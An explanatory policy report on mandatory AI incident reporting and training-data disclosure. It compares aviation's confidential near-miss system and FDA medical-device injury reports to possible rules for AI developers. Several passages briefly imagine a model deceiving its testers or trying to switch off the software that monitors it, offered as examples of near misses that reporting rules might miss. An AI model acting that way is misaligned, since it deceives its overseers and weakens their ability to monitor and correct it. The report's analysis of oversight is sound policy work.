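# Mandatory incident reporting and training-data disclosure for AI developers: what regulators have required and what they learn from it

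## What reporting and disclosure rules are for

Governments have begun to require companies that build artificial intelligence to report incidents and disclose training data. Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong after a system's release, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager. Training-data disclosure means telling an authority or the public what text, images, recordings and other material a model learned from before its release. The European Union and California have adopted rules of both kinds, and China requires training-data records for its regulator. The company that builds a model is its developer (in EU law, its provider), and the organisation that uses the model, such as a hospital or a bank, is its deployer.

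The case for incident reports is that testing misses some failures, because testers can look only for those they have thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists unexpected behaviour, new attacks and unplanned uses as things that testing misses. Someone has to notice these when a system is in use and report them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, gives four other reasons why training data matters to outsiders. An exclusive licence may shut out competitors, the data may contain child abuse images, an attacker may have planted something in it, and the developer may have taken it without the owners' consent. Few developers volunteer this information. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large developers on what they publish,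 and they averaged 32% for openness about where their data came from.

### Six choices in every rule

Bommasani and colleagues say that an incident-reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to include, who reports and who receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and uses seven dimensions. Six choices are enough to describe both incident-reporting and training-data disclosure duties.

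| Choice | In an incident report | In a training-data disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A harm, or an event that could have caused one | Usually the release of a model |
| Deadline | Hours, days or weeks after the company learns of the event | Usually release itself, with later updates |
| Recipient | A regulator, an agency without enforcement powers, or the public | The public or a regulator |
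| Content | What happened, which system, who suffered, the likely cause | Sources, kinds and amounts of data |
| Protection | Confidentiality, anonymity, limits on use as evidence | Room to withhold trade secrets |
| Follow-up | Investigation, warnings to others, penalties | Checks on accuracy, penalties |

How well a reporting rule works depends largely on what triggers a report, and companies can evade a badly written trigger. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A trigger can also be too broad. If every odd output counts, the authority will get more reports than it can handle, so Bommasani and colleagues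 would begin with a tightly defined set of harms and revise it as reports come in.

A short deadline gives regulators an early warning but a poor report, because a company seldom knows the cause in the first days after an incident. For severe events, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a brief notice first and the results of the investigation later.

Who receives the reports affects how frank they are. Companies are wary of telling things to a regulator that can order them to change their products. An agency without such powers tends to earn more trust. The standard example is NASA, which collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the American aviation regulator. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want many reports, since a long list of accidents can reflect badly on its own work. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer publication, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics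 are frequently the first to identify harm.

There is little agreement on what an AI incident report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues compared three reporting frameworks. The European Commission concentrates on identifying the exact product and version. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want detailed technical documents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, asks more about how the deployer was using the system and how much the system did on its own. Sidhu and colleagues trace these differences to the unsettled question of whether a report should explain an incident or merely flag it for someone else to investigate.

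Following up on reports is the expensive part. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing compulsory reports would cost CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to exceed that cost, but if a legislature requires reports without funding staff to read them, the reports will go unread.

### Four purposes, and why they conflict

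Governments want several things from these rules, starting with early warning. A prompt that defeats one language model's safeguards often defeats those of others, so the first company to find a problem has information its competitors need. Governments also want companies to learn from each other's incidents, which takes longer and requires more detail. Investigators compare many events to find a common cause, and engineers at other companies then remove it. A third purpose is accountability, since a report may lead to someone having to pay compensation, accept a fine or withdraw a product. Finally, reports give legislators evidence for later rules. California has amended its data-breach law several times as new threats came to light.

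Reporting for accountability can reduce harm. Kesari found that mandatory breach reports to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, and Wei and Heim think deterrence may be the reason. But they also observe that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two aims require opposite designs.

A report that is useful to other engineers has to state what failed, why, and what the company knew beforehand. A regulator preparing a fine, or a lawyer preparing a claim, would want the same three facts. So a company that expects punishment has reason to report late, describe the cause vaguely, or decide that the event never met the trigger. A legal duty does not remove this temptation to underreport. Bommasani and colleagues point to low rates of compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and they expect reporting to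 work better where companies and regulators share an interest in the risk, or where the law gives some protection to those who report.

Commercial fears discourage reporting, as legal fears do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), warns that companies may underreport incidents to avoid exposing intellectual property. It cites the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

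The conflict is sharpest over near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a 2016 hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, which found that 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. Near misses are also easy to hide, since there is no victim to complain. Wei and Heim report a consensus among safety researchers that nobody should be penalized for reporting their own near miss. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument that makes reporting near misses a binding duty. In that sample, only India treated the absence of a penalty as a deliberate choice, in its guidelines for a national incident database.

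*Beyond Predictable Paths* offers European aviation as evidence that a government can have both candour and accountability, since EU law there combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. Protection alone does not guarantee reports, however. When the American rail regulator copied aviation's confidential scheme, only 23 of some 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI may turn out more like rail, because developers compete fiercely and have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's schemes. They suggest building separate channels for learning and accountability, which seems more promising than using a single form for both.

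### What public databases contain

Volunteers and international bodies were collecting AI incidents before most of these duties existed. McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of its failures. His model was aviation, where investigators examine each accident and publish their findings. The database has no investigators; members of the public submit links, mostly to press articles, and editors group articles about the same event under one number.

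The resulting database is a good record of what the public heard but has little detail about what went wrong. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed all 962 incidents then in the database, along with their 4,743 attached reports. They accepted the criticism that press coverage rarely has enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same error. The database's editors had tried to fill this gap by inviting companies to respond, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had a response. Richards and colleagues still find the database valuable for studying who answers for a harm and who stays silent.

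The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (since renamed the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor) covers more material with less human involvement. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. Around 10 incidents and hazards a day remain by one figure in that document, and 30 by another. The OECD expects that it finds only a subset of the events that occur.

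For an event to reach either collection, someone must notice it, connect it to an AI system and make it public, and a news outlet usually has to take an interest. Many events are never noticed or never connected to an AI system. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn that harms inside private organisations and harms to marginalised groups are likely to be underrepresented. If a developer's staff discover that a model has deceived its testers, or that an intruder has copied it, no reporter will know unless somebody talks. Slow harms are missed too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion rarely produces a single event to report. Language also affects which events are recorded. The AI Incident Database (2026) added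 109 incidents between February and April, including some older events that an editor had found by searching the Balkan press.

Companies disclose little about AI incidents unprompted. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important, but it has no special rule for AI incidents. In *Whose Risks Count*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents from public databases to the filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. For half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned even that general type of risk, either before the incident or in its next periodic filing. The study covered only publicly known incidents, so it cannot show how many others never became public.

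Counts of recorded incidents can easily mislead. TIME reported, using figures from the AI Incident Database, that recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but cautioned that part of the rise came from heavier press coverage. OECD figures show that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count combines: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the system, and how often it does harm each time they use it. Only the last measures danger, and isolating it requires data on use (exposure data), which developers have but seldom publish.

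In the same paper, Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. From the AI Incident Database, they obtained a count of 2 for 2024 and a range of 10,014 to 110,025 for 2025. The count rose because the 2025 entries included broad accounts as well as individual cases, and one of those accounts drew on a statement by OpenAI about the number of its users, not because chatbots had become thousands of times more dangerous in a year. A single figure from a company's own logs can add more to such a count than all the cases journalists have found.

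### Two definitions of an incident

The two collections also count different things. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm, but have not, separately as hazards.

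The AI Incident Database uses a single category, "incident", for any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The word "alleged" is there because the editors record what sources claim without judging whether it is true. "Near harm" is narrower than the OECD's "hazard" because Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that would readily have led to harm if something outside the system had not intervened. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because its own safeguard prevented the harm. The editors class a weakness that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has exploited as an "issue", not an incident.

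The robot that stops itself is an awkward case for AI developers. Suppose a model tries to disable the software that monitors it, and the software blocks the attempt. The OECD's definition would make this a hazard at most, and the database's definition of near harm probably excludes it, yet the company's engineers and its rivals could learn a good deal from it. Legislators have mostly followed the OECD in requiring actual harm, though one of California's four reportable events requires no injury.

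### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information, such as a soft drink recipe, that has value because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and has no fixed term, but it lasts only as long as the secrecy does, so a rule that compels publication can destroy it. Developers treat training data as a trade secret because it takes money and experiment to work out which sources to use, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix them, and a rival who learned this could skip much of the work. Secrecy also helps developers avoid lawsuits, since an author who cannot find out whether a developer used her book will struggle to sue over it.

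The harm a disclosure does to a developer depends on how detailed it is and who reads it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing what competitors already know does little damage, and that more sensitive material can go to the government alone, provided the government can keep it safe. They also think developers are still so far from the best available practice that they could reveal much more with little or no harm to their legitimate secrets. Not all developers accept this, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged California's training-data law on constitutional grounds.

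## Aviation: compulsory accident reports and confidential reports of near misses

Proposals for AI incident reporting often start from aviation, which collects reports through two channels. Airlines and other operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the government. Separately, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses and their own mistakes in confidence, usually without punishment. In the United States, neither kind of report goes to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

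### Compulsory reports

American aircraft operators report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them but has no power to write safety rules or punish anyone for breaking them. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, the online text of the federal rule, defines an accident as an event that kills or seriously injures someone, or substantially damages the aircraft, between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time the last person leaves. The rule also defines serious injury and substantial damage, which leaves little room for dispute about what counts as an accident. For example, any broken bone is a serious injury unless it is a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose, and a dent in the aircraft's skin is not substantial damage.

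Operators must also report certain events even if nobody was hurt. These include a fire in flight, a flight control failure, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and a runway intrusion that forces a crew to act at once to avoid a collision. Crews can recognise all of these without knowing what caused them, so a company cannot delay reporting until it has found the cause.

The operator must notify the nearest NTSB office immediately, giving whatever it knows about the aircraft, its position, the weather and the casualties. After an accident, it has 10 days to file a written report, with a statement from every crew member who is able to write one. It must also preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and internal documents until the board takes or releases them.

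The European Union requires people to report more near misses. Its Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report any listed event that could pose a significant risk to safety, within 72 hours of learning of it. Their employer then has 72 hours to pass the report to the national aviation authority. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and its final results, in principle, within three months. Staff can report anything else through a voluntary scheme.

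The regulation also specifies what each report must contain and gives authorities a common way of ranking risks, according to *AI for Safety Data Management*, a presentation by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. EASA links part of the rise in European reports between 2016 and 2023 to the regulation. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025.

The regulation uses a principle called "just culture" to protect people who make reports. It exempts front-line staff from punishment for acts or omissions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only from a report, and employers may not penalise the person who reported it. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor can sometimes intervene.

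There is some evidence that people in other fields stay silent without such protection. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) compared interviews with 15 laboratory workers, who had no just-culture rule, and five aviation workers, who had one. The laboratory workers were extremely reluctant to report incidents. The interviews were too few, and the two workplaces too different, to show how much of this reluctance came from the lack of a rule.

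### Why NASA receives the confidential reports

The American confidential channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. Approaching Dulles airport near Washington, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to NASA (2021). The NTSB discovered that a United crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

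The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, but it recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could take away their licences, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. It therefore asked NASA, which has no such power, to receive and analyse the reports, and NASA began doing so in April 1976. The FAA still pays for the system and grants the legal protection.

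That protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to discipline the person who sent it, and NASA does not tell the FAA who that person is. But the FAA may learn of the same mistake in another way, for instance from a controller who saw it on radar. In that case the pilot can still escape a fine or a suspended licence, under conditions that NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces from the FAA's policy:

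- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The immunity is also limited because the FAA waives only the penalty and can still record that the pilot broke the rule. Excluding accidents keeps the two reporting systems separate, so a pilot cannot avoid the consequences of a crash by reporting it to NASA.

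### From a report to an alert

In 2023 NASA learned that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the holding pattern at Gipper, a radio beacon in airspace managed by controllers at the Chicago centre. A holding pattern is an oval circuit that aircraft fly while waiting near a beacon. Because of the discrepancy, a pilot could turn one way while the controller expected the opposite.

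Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen every report within five working days for hazards that need fixing soon. They may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. If they find a hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can correct it. The Gipper alert went to an FAA office, which confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago centre and expected to have the charts corrected by October 5, 2023.

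NASA also has to give reporters proof of filing without keeping their names. The top strip of the report form carries the reporter's name and address and the date of receipt. NASA returns this strip to the reporter after analyzing the report and keeps no copy. If the FAA later opens a case, the pilot produces the strip to show that the report arrived in time. NASA publishes a selection of the reports in a public database, with identifying details removed, and destroys the originals. After receiving about 1.4 million reports, NASA stated that it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

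The alerts have no legal force, so an airport or manufacturer can choose not to act on one. NASA's *Program Outputs* states that the system "has no direct operational authority of its own". Some recipients do act. Los Angeles airport, for example, agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather.

According to the programme briefing, NASA received 90,100 reports in 2014, 107,879 in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. In its 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, about 85% of them forwarded by airlines from their own reporting programmes. Most people who report therefore tell their employer as well as NASA, so the system now depends on airlines' cooperation as well as pilots' trust.

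From 2014 to 2023 the staff issued about 1,560 alerts on some 928,000 reports, roughly one for every 600. But accidents alone would give investigators few cases to study, since Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts only 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025.

The lives saved by the reports are harder to count. NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 rule against distracting activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and to the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision. It concedes that nobody can count the accidents prevented. McGregor cites an estimate that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and attributes part of the fall to shared incident records. Engines, radar and training also improved over those decades, so how much the records contributed is unknown.

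### Why voluntary reports cannot give accident rates

These reports cannot be used to calculate how dangerous flying is. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, notes that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it demonstrably is not. Reporting is voluntary, and the immunity gives a pilot who thinks the FAA noticed a mistake a stronger reason to write to NASA within 10 days than a pilot whose mistake nobody saw. Several people may report the same event, and an airline that begins forwarding its reports raises the total even if no more incidents occur. Reports fell by 39% in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet.

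Calculating a rate requires a complete count of events and a measure of exposure. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Winter 2026* (2026), from an American committee on the safety of private and other non-airline flying, estimates 0.47 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the first months of fiscal 2026. The count is good because operators have to report fatal accidents and can hardly hide them, and flight hours measure the exposure. When events are rare, a percentage change can mislead even if it comes from an official count. The increase in AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* amounts to about four more incursions, since the FAA had counted nine severe ones in fiscal 2024.

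Voluntary reports help reveal that a hazard exists and how it works. One report of two conflicting charts is enough reason to correct them, even if no other pilot mentioned the problem.

### Independent investigators

The FAA both regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, which is a good reason for another agency to investigate crashes. The misunderstanding that brought down Flight 514 was between the crew and the FAA's controllers, so an FAA investigator would have had to judge colleagues, and perhaps the rules they worked under. The NTSB can criticise the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. American law also bars the board's report from being used as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to be guarded.

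The NTSB mainly gives advice. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new safety recommendations, covering all kinds of transport. Regulators do not always use the information they already have. According to AVweb, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no integrated approach to analysing its runway incursion data.

Independent investigations can be slow, and some produce no public report. Investigators worldwide had released final reports on only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and on about 41% of the fatal ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures in Airways, an aviation magazine.

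The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis, as summarised in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), wants the European Union to apply both of these ideas to AI by separating the reporting of incidents from liability for them and creating independent authorities to investigate. Under the AI Act, providers report serious incidents to authorities that also enforce the Act. Separation would not abolish liability. In aviation, the FAA can still act on evidence it finds itself, and victims can still sue. Ansari adds that without separate institutions, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

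### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aviation's confidential channel protects individuals, whereas the AI Act's reporting duty falls on companies. According to NASA's filing, its reports come from individuals and not from business entities, and the FAA waives fines and penalties against a pilot's licence. An engineer at an AI developer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear for her job, so the European rule against retaliation by employers would help her more than a copy of the FAA's waiver. Shielding the company's own reports would be a bigger concession than aviation makes to pilots, because a company may have profited from the shortcut that caused the harm.

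The aviation industry also agrees on what normal operation is, so the NTSB can list in advance which events must be reported, such as an airliner landing on a taxiway. McGregor points out that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, while people can use AI in any setting. Wei and Heim add that language models may show new abilities after release, creating unforeseen kinds of incidents. An AI investigator would need to understand industries as different as healthcare and banking, or hand many cases to the authorities that already oversee them.

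Aviation also differs from AI in who reports incidents. In February 2026, more than nine in ten reports to NASA came from pilots, cabin crew, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers, whose training helps them recognise a near miss. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad.

The comparison works better inside the leading AI developers. They are few, their staff are experts, and they hold detailed records of what their models did. An engineer who sees a model try to switch off its monitoring is in much the same position as a pilot who has narrowly missed a mountain. But reports are hard to keep anonymous in such a small industry. NASA removes the names of companies as well as people, which works because many airlines fly the same aircraft. A detailed account of a failure in a leading AI model might identify its developer to its rivals. *Beyond Predictable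 Paths* proposes replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. With so few developers, those categories would have to be very broad, and the reports would lose the kind of detail that makes pilots' accounts useful to other pilots.

NASA also runs the confidential rail scheme that so few railroads joined. Railway staff get protection similar to pilots' only if their employer has signed an agreement with the rail regulator, so if a company refuses, its whole workforce goes without. An AI scheme that depended on developers' consent would have the same weakness. The aviation and rail programmes each cost roughly $3 million to run, but NASA expects only about 4,000 rail reports a year. That is fewer than aviation produces, partly because rail has a smaller workforce.

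## Medical devices: what the FDA's injury reports show about AI products

Medical device makers must report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unlike railroads, which can stay out of the confidential scheme. The FDA also authorises these companies' products for sale in the United States, and it publishes most of the reports it receives. Many of the products now contain AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for effects on patients such as deaths or hospital readmissions. With so little evidence from before release, doctors and regulators rely heavily on the reports filed afterwards.

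### Who must report, and how fast

The reporting rule, Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1995. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) summarise its triggers in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, so the rule covers some near misses. Poor design, bad labelling and users' mistakes count as causes, as do breakages.

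The manufacturer has 30 days from learning of the event to report it, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers and hospitals must report too. Part 803 gives a hospital 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

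Thirty days is long by international standards. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five authorities, notes that the European Union gives manufacturers two days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. China requires manufacturers to report a death within 24 hours.

For decades the FDA has published the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each entry names the product and its maker. Under Part 803, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, but competitors and injured patients' lawyers can read it.

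In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database for everything it regulates, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. It was replacing seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million a year to run. The new system is meant to show reports in real time instead of every quarter. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note to companies, the law firm Morgan Lewis says the duty to report has not changed. The firm expects the public to be able to search device reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covered only the last decade, and warns that plaintiffs' lawyers may do their own analyses.

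### Late and undated reports

Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and his colleagues checked whether manufacturers meet the 30-day deadline. They compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report, using 4,432,548 reports that arrived between September 2019 and December 2022. *The BMJ* published the results in March 2025, and BMJ Group reported them in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

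| Time from learning of the event to reporting it | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes undated reports, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late, and 1,004 of those concerned deaths. Two-thirds of the late reports were more than five months overdue, which ordinary paperwork delays are unlikely to explain. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

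Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that most companies can meet the deadline. Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters and then enforcement against companies that miss it, MedTech Dive reported.

The study relied on manufacturers' own dates, so a company that misstated when it learned of an event would appear to have reported on time. It also could not count events that companies never reported. Companies can hold back a large number of reports. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. Reporters at the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica later found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

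The FDA had ordered only four device recalls since 1990, according to a December 2025 report by Congress's auditors cited by CEPR, a think tank critical of the agency. Companies started nearly all the others themselves. Some may have acted because they expected an order, so the count of four probably understates the FDA's influence.

### Reports the public could not see

For years the FDA also let some manufacturers keep their reports out of MAUDE. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, exempt companies sent the agency a private spreadsheet every quarter instead of a public report on each event. According to the trade magazine Medical Device Developments, the FDA wanted to save work for small teams that faced a huge volume of reports.

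Few people outside the FDA knew how much these spreadsheets contained until KFF Health News obtained agency records for *Hidden Harm*. Companies had used the programme to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. Over a million reports, spanning about 15 years, were in a database that only the FDA could open. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports in MAUDE for 2015 to 2019, which suggests MAUDE was receiving about a million a year. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for problems with a device in 2017 may therefore have missed about a third of the events that manufacturers had reported.

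An FDA spokeswoman told KFF Health News that the programme had made reviews more efficient without sacrificing their quality. That may have been true for the FDA's reviewers, who could read the spreadsheets, but surgeons choosing a device could not, nor could researchers looking for patterns the FDA had overlooked. According to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026), the programme concealed severe injuries as well as minor faults.

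The FDA revoked most of the exemptions in 2017, while setting up a replacement that required companies to file a public summary. Getting details of the incidents behind a summary required a freedom-of-information request, which could take up to two years. In 2019 the agency ended alternative summary reporting altogether, "in the spirit of public transparency".

Manufacturers still relied on summary reports, however, and increasingly so, according to a November 2026 study in *The BMJ* that Kenner describes. They filed them under exemptions that the FDA never made public. The summaries were poor. In 57% of them, the manufacturer classed the event as "without identified device or use problem", and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" to describe what went wrong with the device. In 11%, the manufacturer stated that the report covered a single event when it covered several, which hid nearly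 12,000 events from anyone counting reports.

An authority that receives AI incident reports could easily make the same bargain. If a developer with hundreds of millions of users has thousands of similar incidents to report, the developer and the authority will both prefer a spreadsheet to individual reports. The FDA's experience suggests that the authority should at least publish any exemptions it grants and the number of events each summary covers.

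### What companies report about AI devices

Babic and colleagues did the first systematic study of MAUDE reports on AI devices. They matched the FDA's list of AI products with its records of devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 (the FDA usually clears a device when it judges it similar enough to a product already on sale). This gave them 823 devices and 943 reports. In Everhart's data, the FDA received nearly four times that many reports on an average day.

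Another study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse event, a lower rate than for other cleared devices. This could mean that AI devices are safer, since software that reads a scan cannot burn or cut anyone, or that their errors go unnoticed.

Most of the 943 reports concerned two products. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples accounted for 319, usually because it had named the wrong microbe, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor accounted for 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. This is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the four most-reported product types account for 82%. By either figure, the database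 contains almost nothing about most AI devices on the market.

Babic and colleagues do not conclude that the two products are bad, because the makers may be more diligent about reporting and MAUDE has no data on how often people use each device.

The reports are a poor guide to what the AI did. Only two of the 943 recorded a death. Both people had used the Dario monitor, and neither family gave the company any reason to blame the device. Another report described a patient who developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure after a HeartFlow test for heart disease came back negative. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts. Some reported malfunctions of the Dario monitor were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

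By contrast, MAUDE held only two reports on the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely. In both cases, the platform had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Nobody came to serious harm, but a similar failure could kill a patient. Ranking devices by number of reports would put WAVE near the bottom.

The 943 reports also all lacked the event's location. About a third (32%) lacked the date, compared with 22% for devices in general, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 13%. Location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients.

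### Failures that no single patient reveals

A deeper problem is that even a complete report on a single event may not reveal that a model is wrong. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that tells 100 patients that each has an 80% chance of having a certain disease. About 20 of them should turn out to be healthy, so if 70 do, the model is badly wrong. But a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to suspect a malfunction, because the model gave that patient a 20% chance of being healthy. The error appears only when someone looks at the 100 results together, and under Part 803 manufacturers report events individually.

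A gradual decline in accuracy goes unreported for the same reason. Suppose a model misses six cancers in every 100 when it goes on sale and 12 in every 100 three years later. Six more patients in every 100 now go untreated, but nobody can say which six, and doctors expected the model to miss some. Nothing has broken, either. The software may be identical to the version the FDA cleared, but the conditions in which it is used have changed.

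Babic and colleagues distinguish two such changes. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, as it might if a hospital used a model built for general admissions to manage the queue for intensive care. In covariate shift, that relationship holds but the mix of patients changes, for example if a glucose model trained on obese younger men were used for older men who are not obese. Neither change is an adverse event under the FDA's rules, so the form has no place to record either one.

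A model can also fail one group of patients while its overall accuracy looks good. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so wrongly flags harmless moles more often in pale patients. Each of these patients would get an unnecessary scare, and perhaps a biopsy, without knowing that the detector works better for people with darker skin. Finding the pattern requires the model's outputs for many patients, their confirmed diagnoses and a record of which group each belongs to, and MAUDE reports do not provide this information.

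The FDA's vocabulary for describing faults still comes largely from hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used the international coding scheme that corresponds to the FDA's codes, in which only one of the 27 main categories covers software, including AI. FDA data on all devices for June to October 2026 show which terms companies chose. The most common term, used 250,506 times, was for incorrect or imprecise results, and the next was for implants that had failed to bond with bone. Companies chose "Computer Software Problem" 10,231 times, less often than the term for "no appropriate code available", which they chose 13,293 times. A company can file a model's wrong diagnosis under incorrect results, but researchers will then find it mixed in with reports of faulty glucose meters.

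Some failures are never reported. If a triage tool gives useless advice, busy doctors will probably ignore it, and few will think to tell the manufacturer. A rule that required AI developers to report only incidents with an identifiable victim would have similar gaps. A chatbot whose medical advice became slightly worse after an update could harm many people without causing a clear incident.

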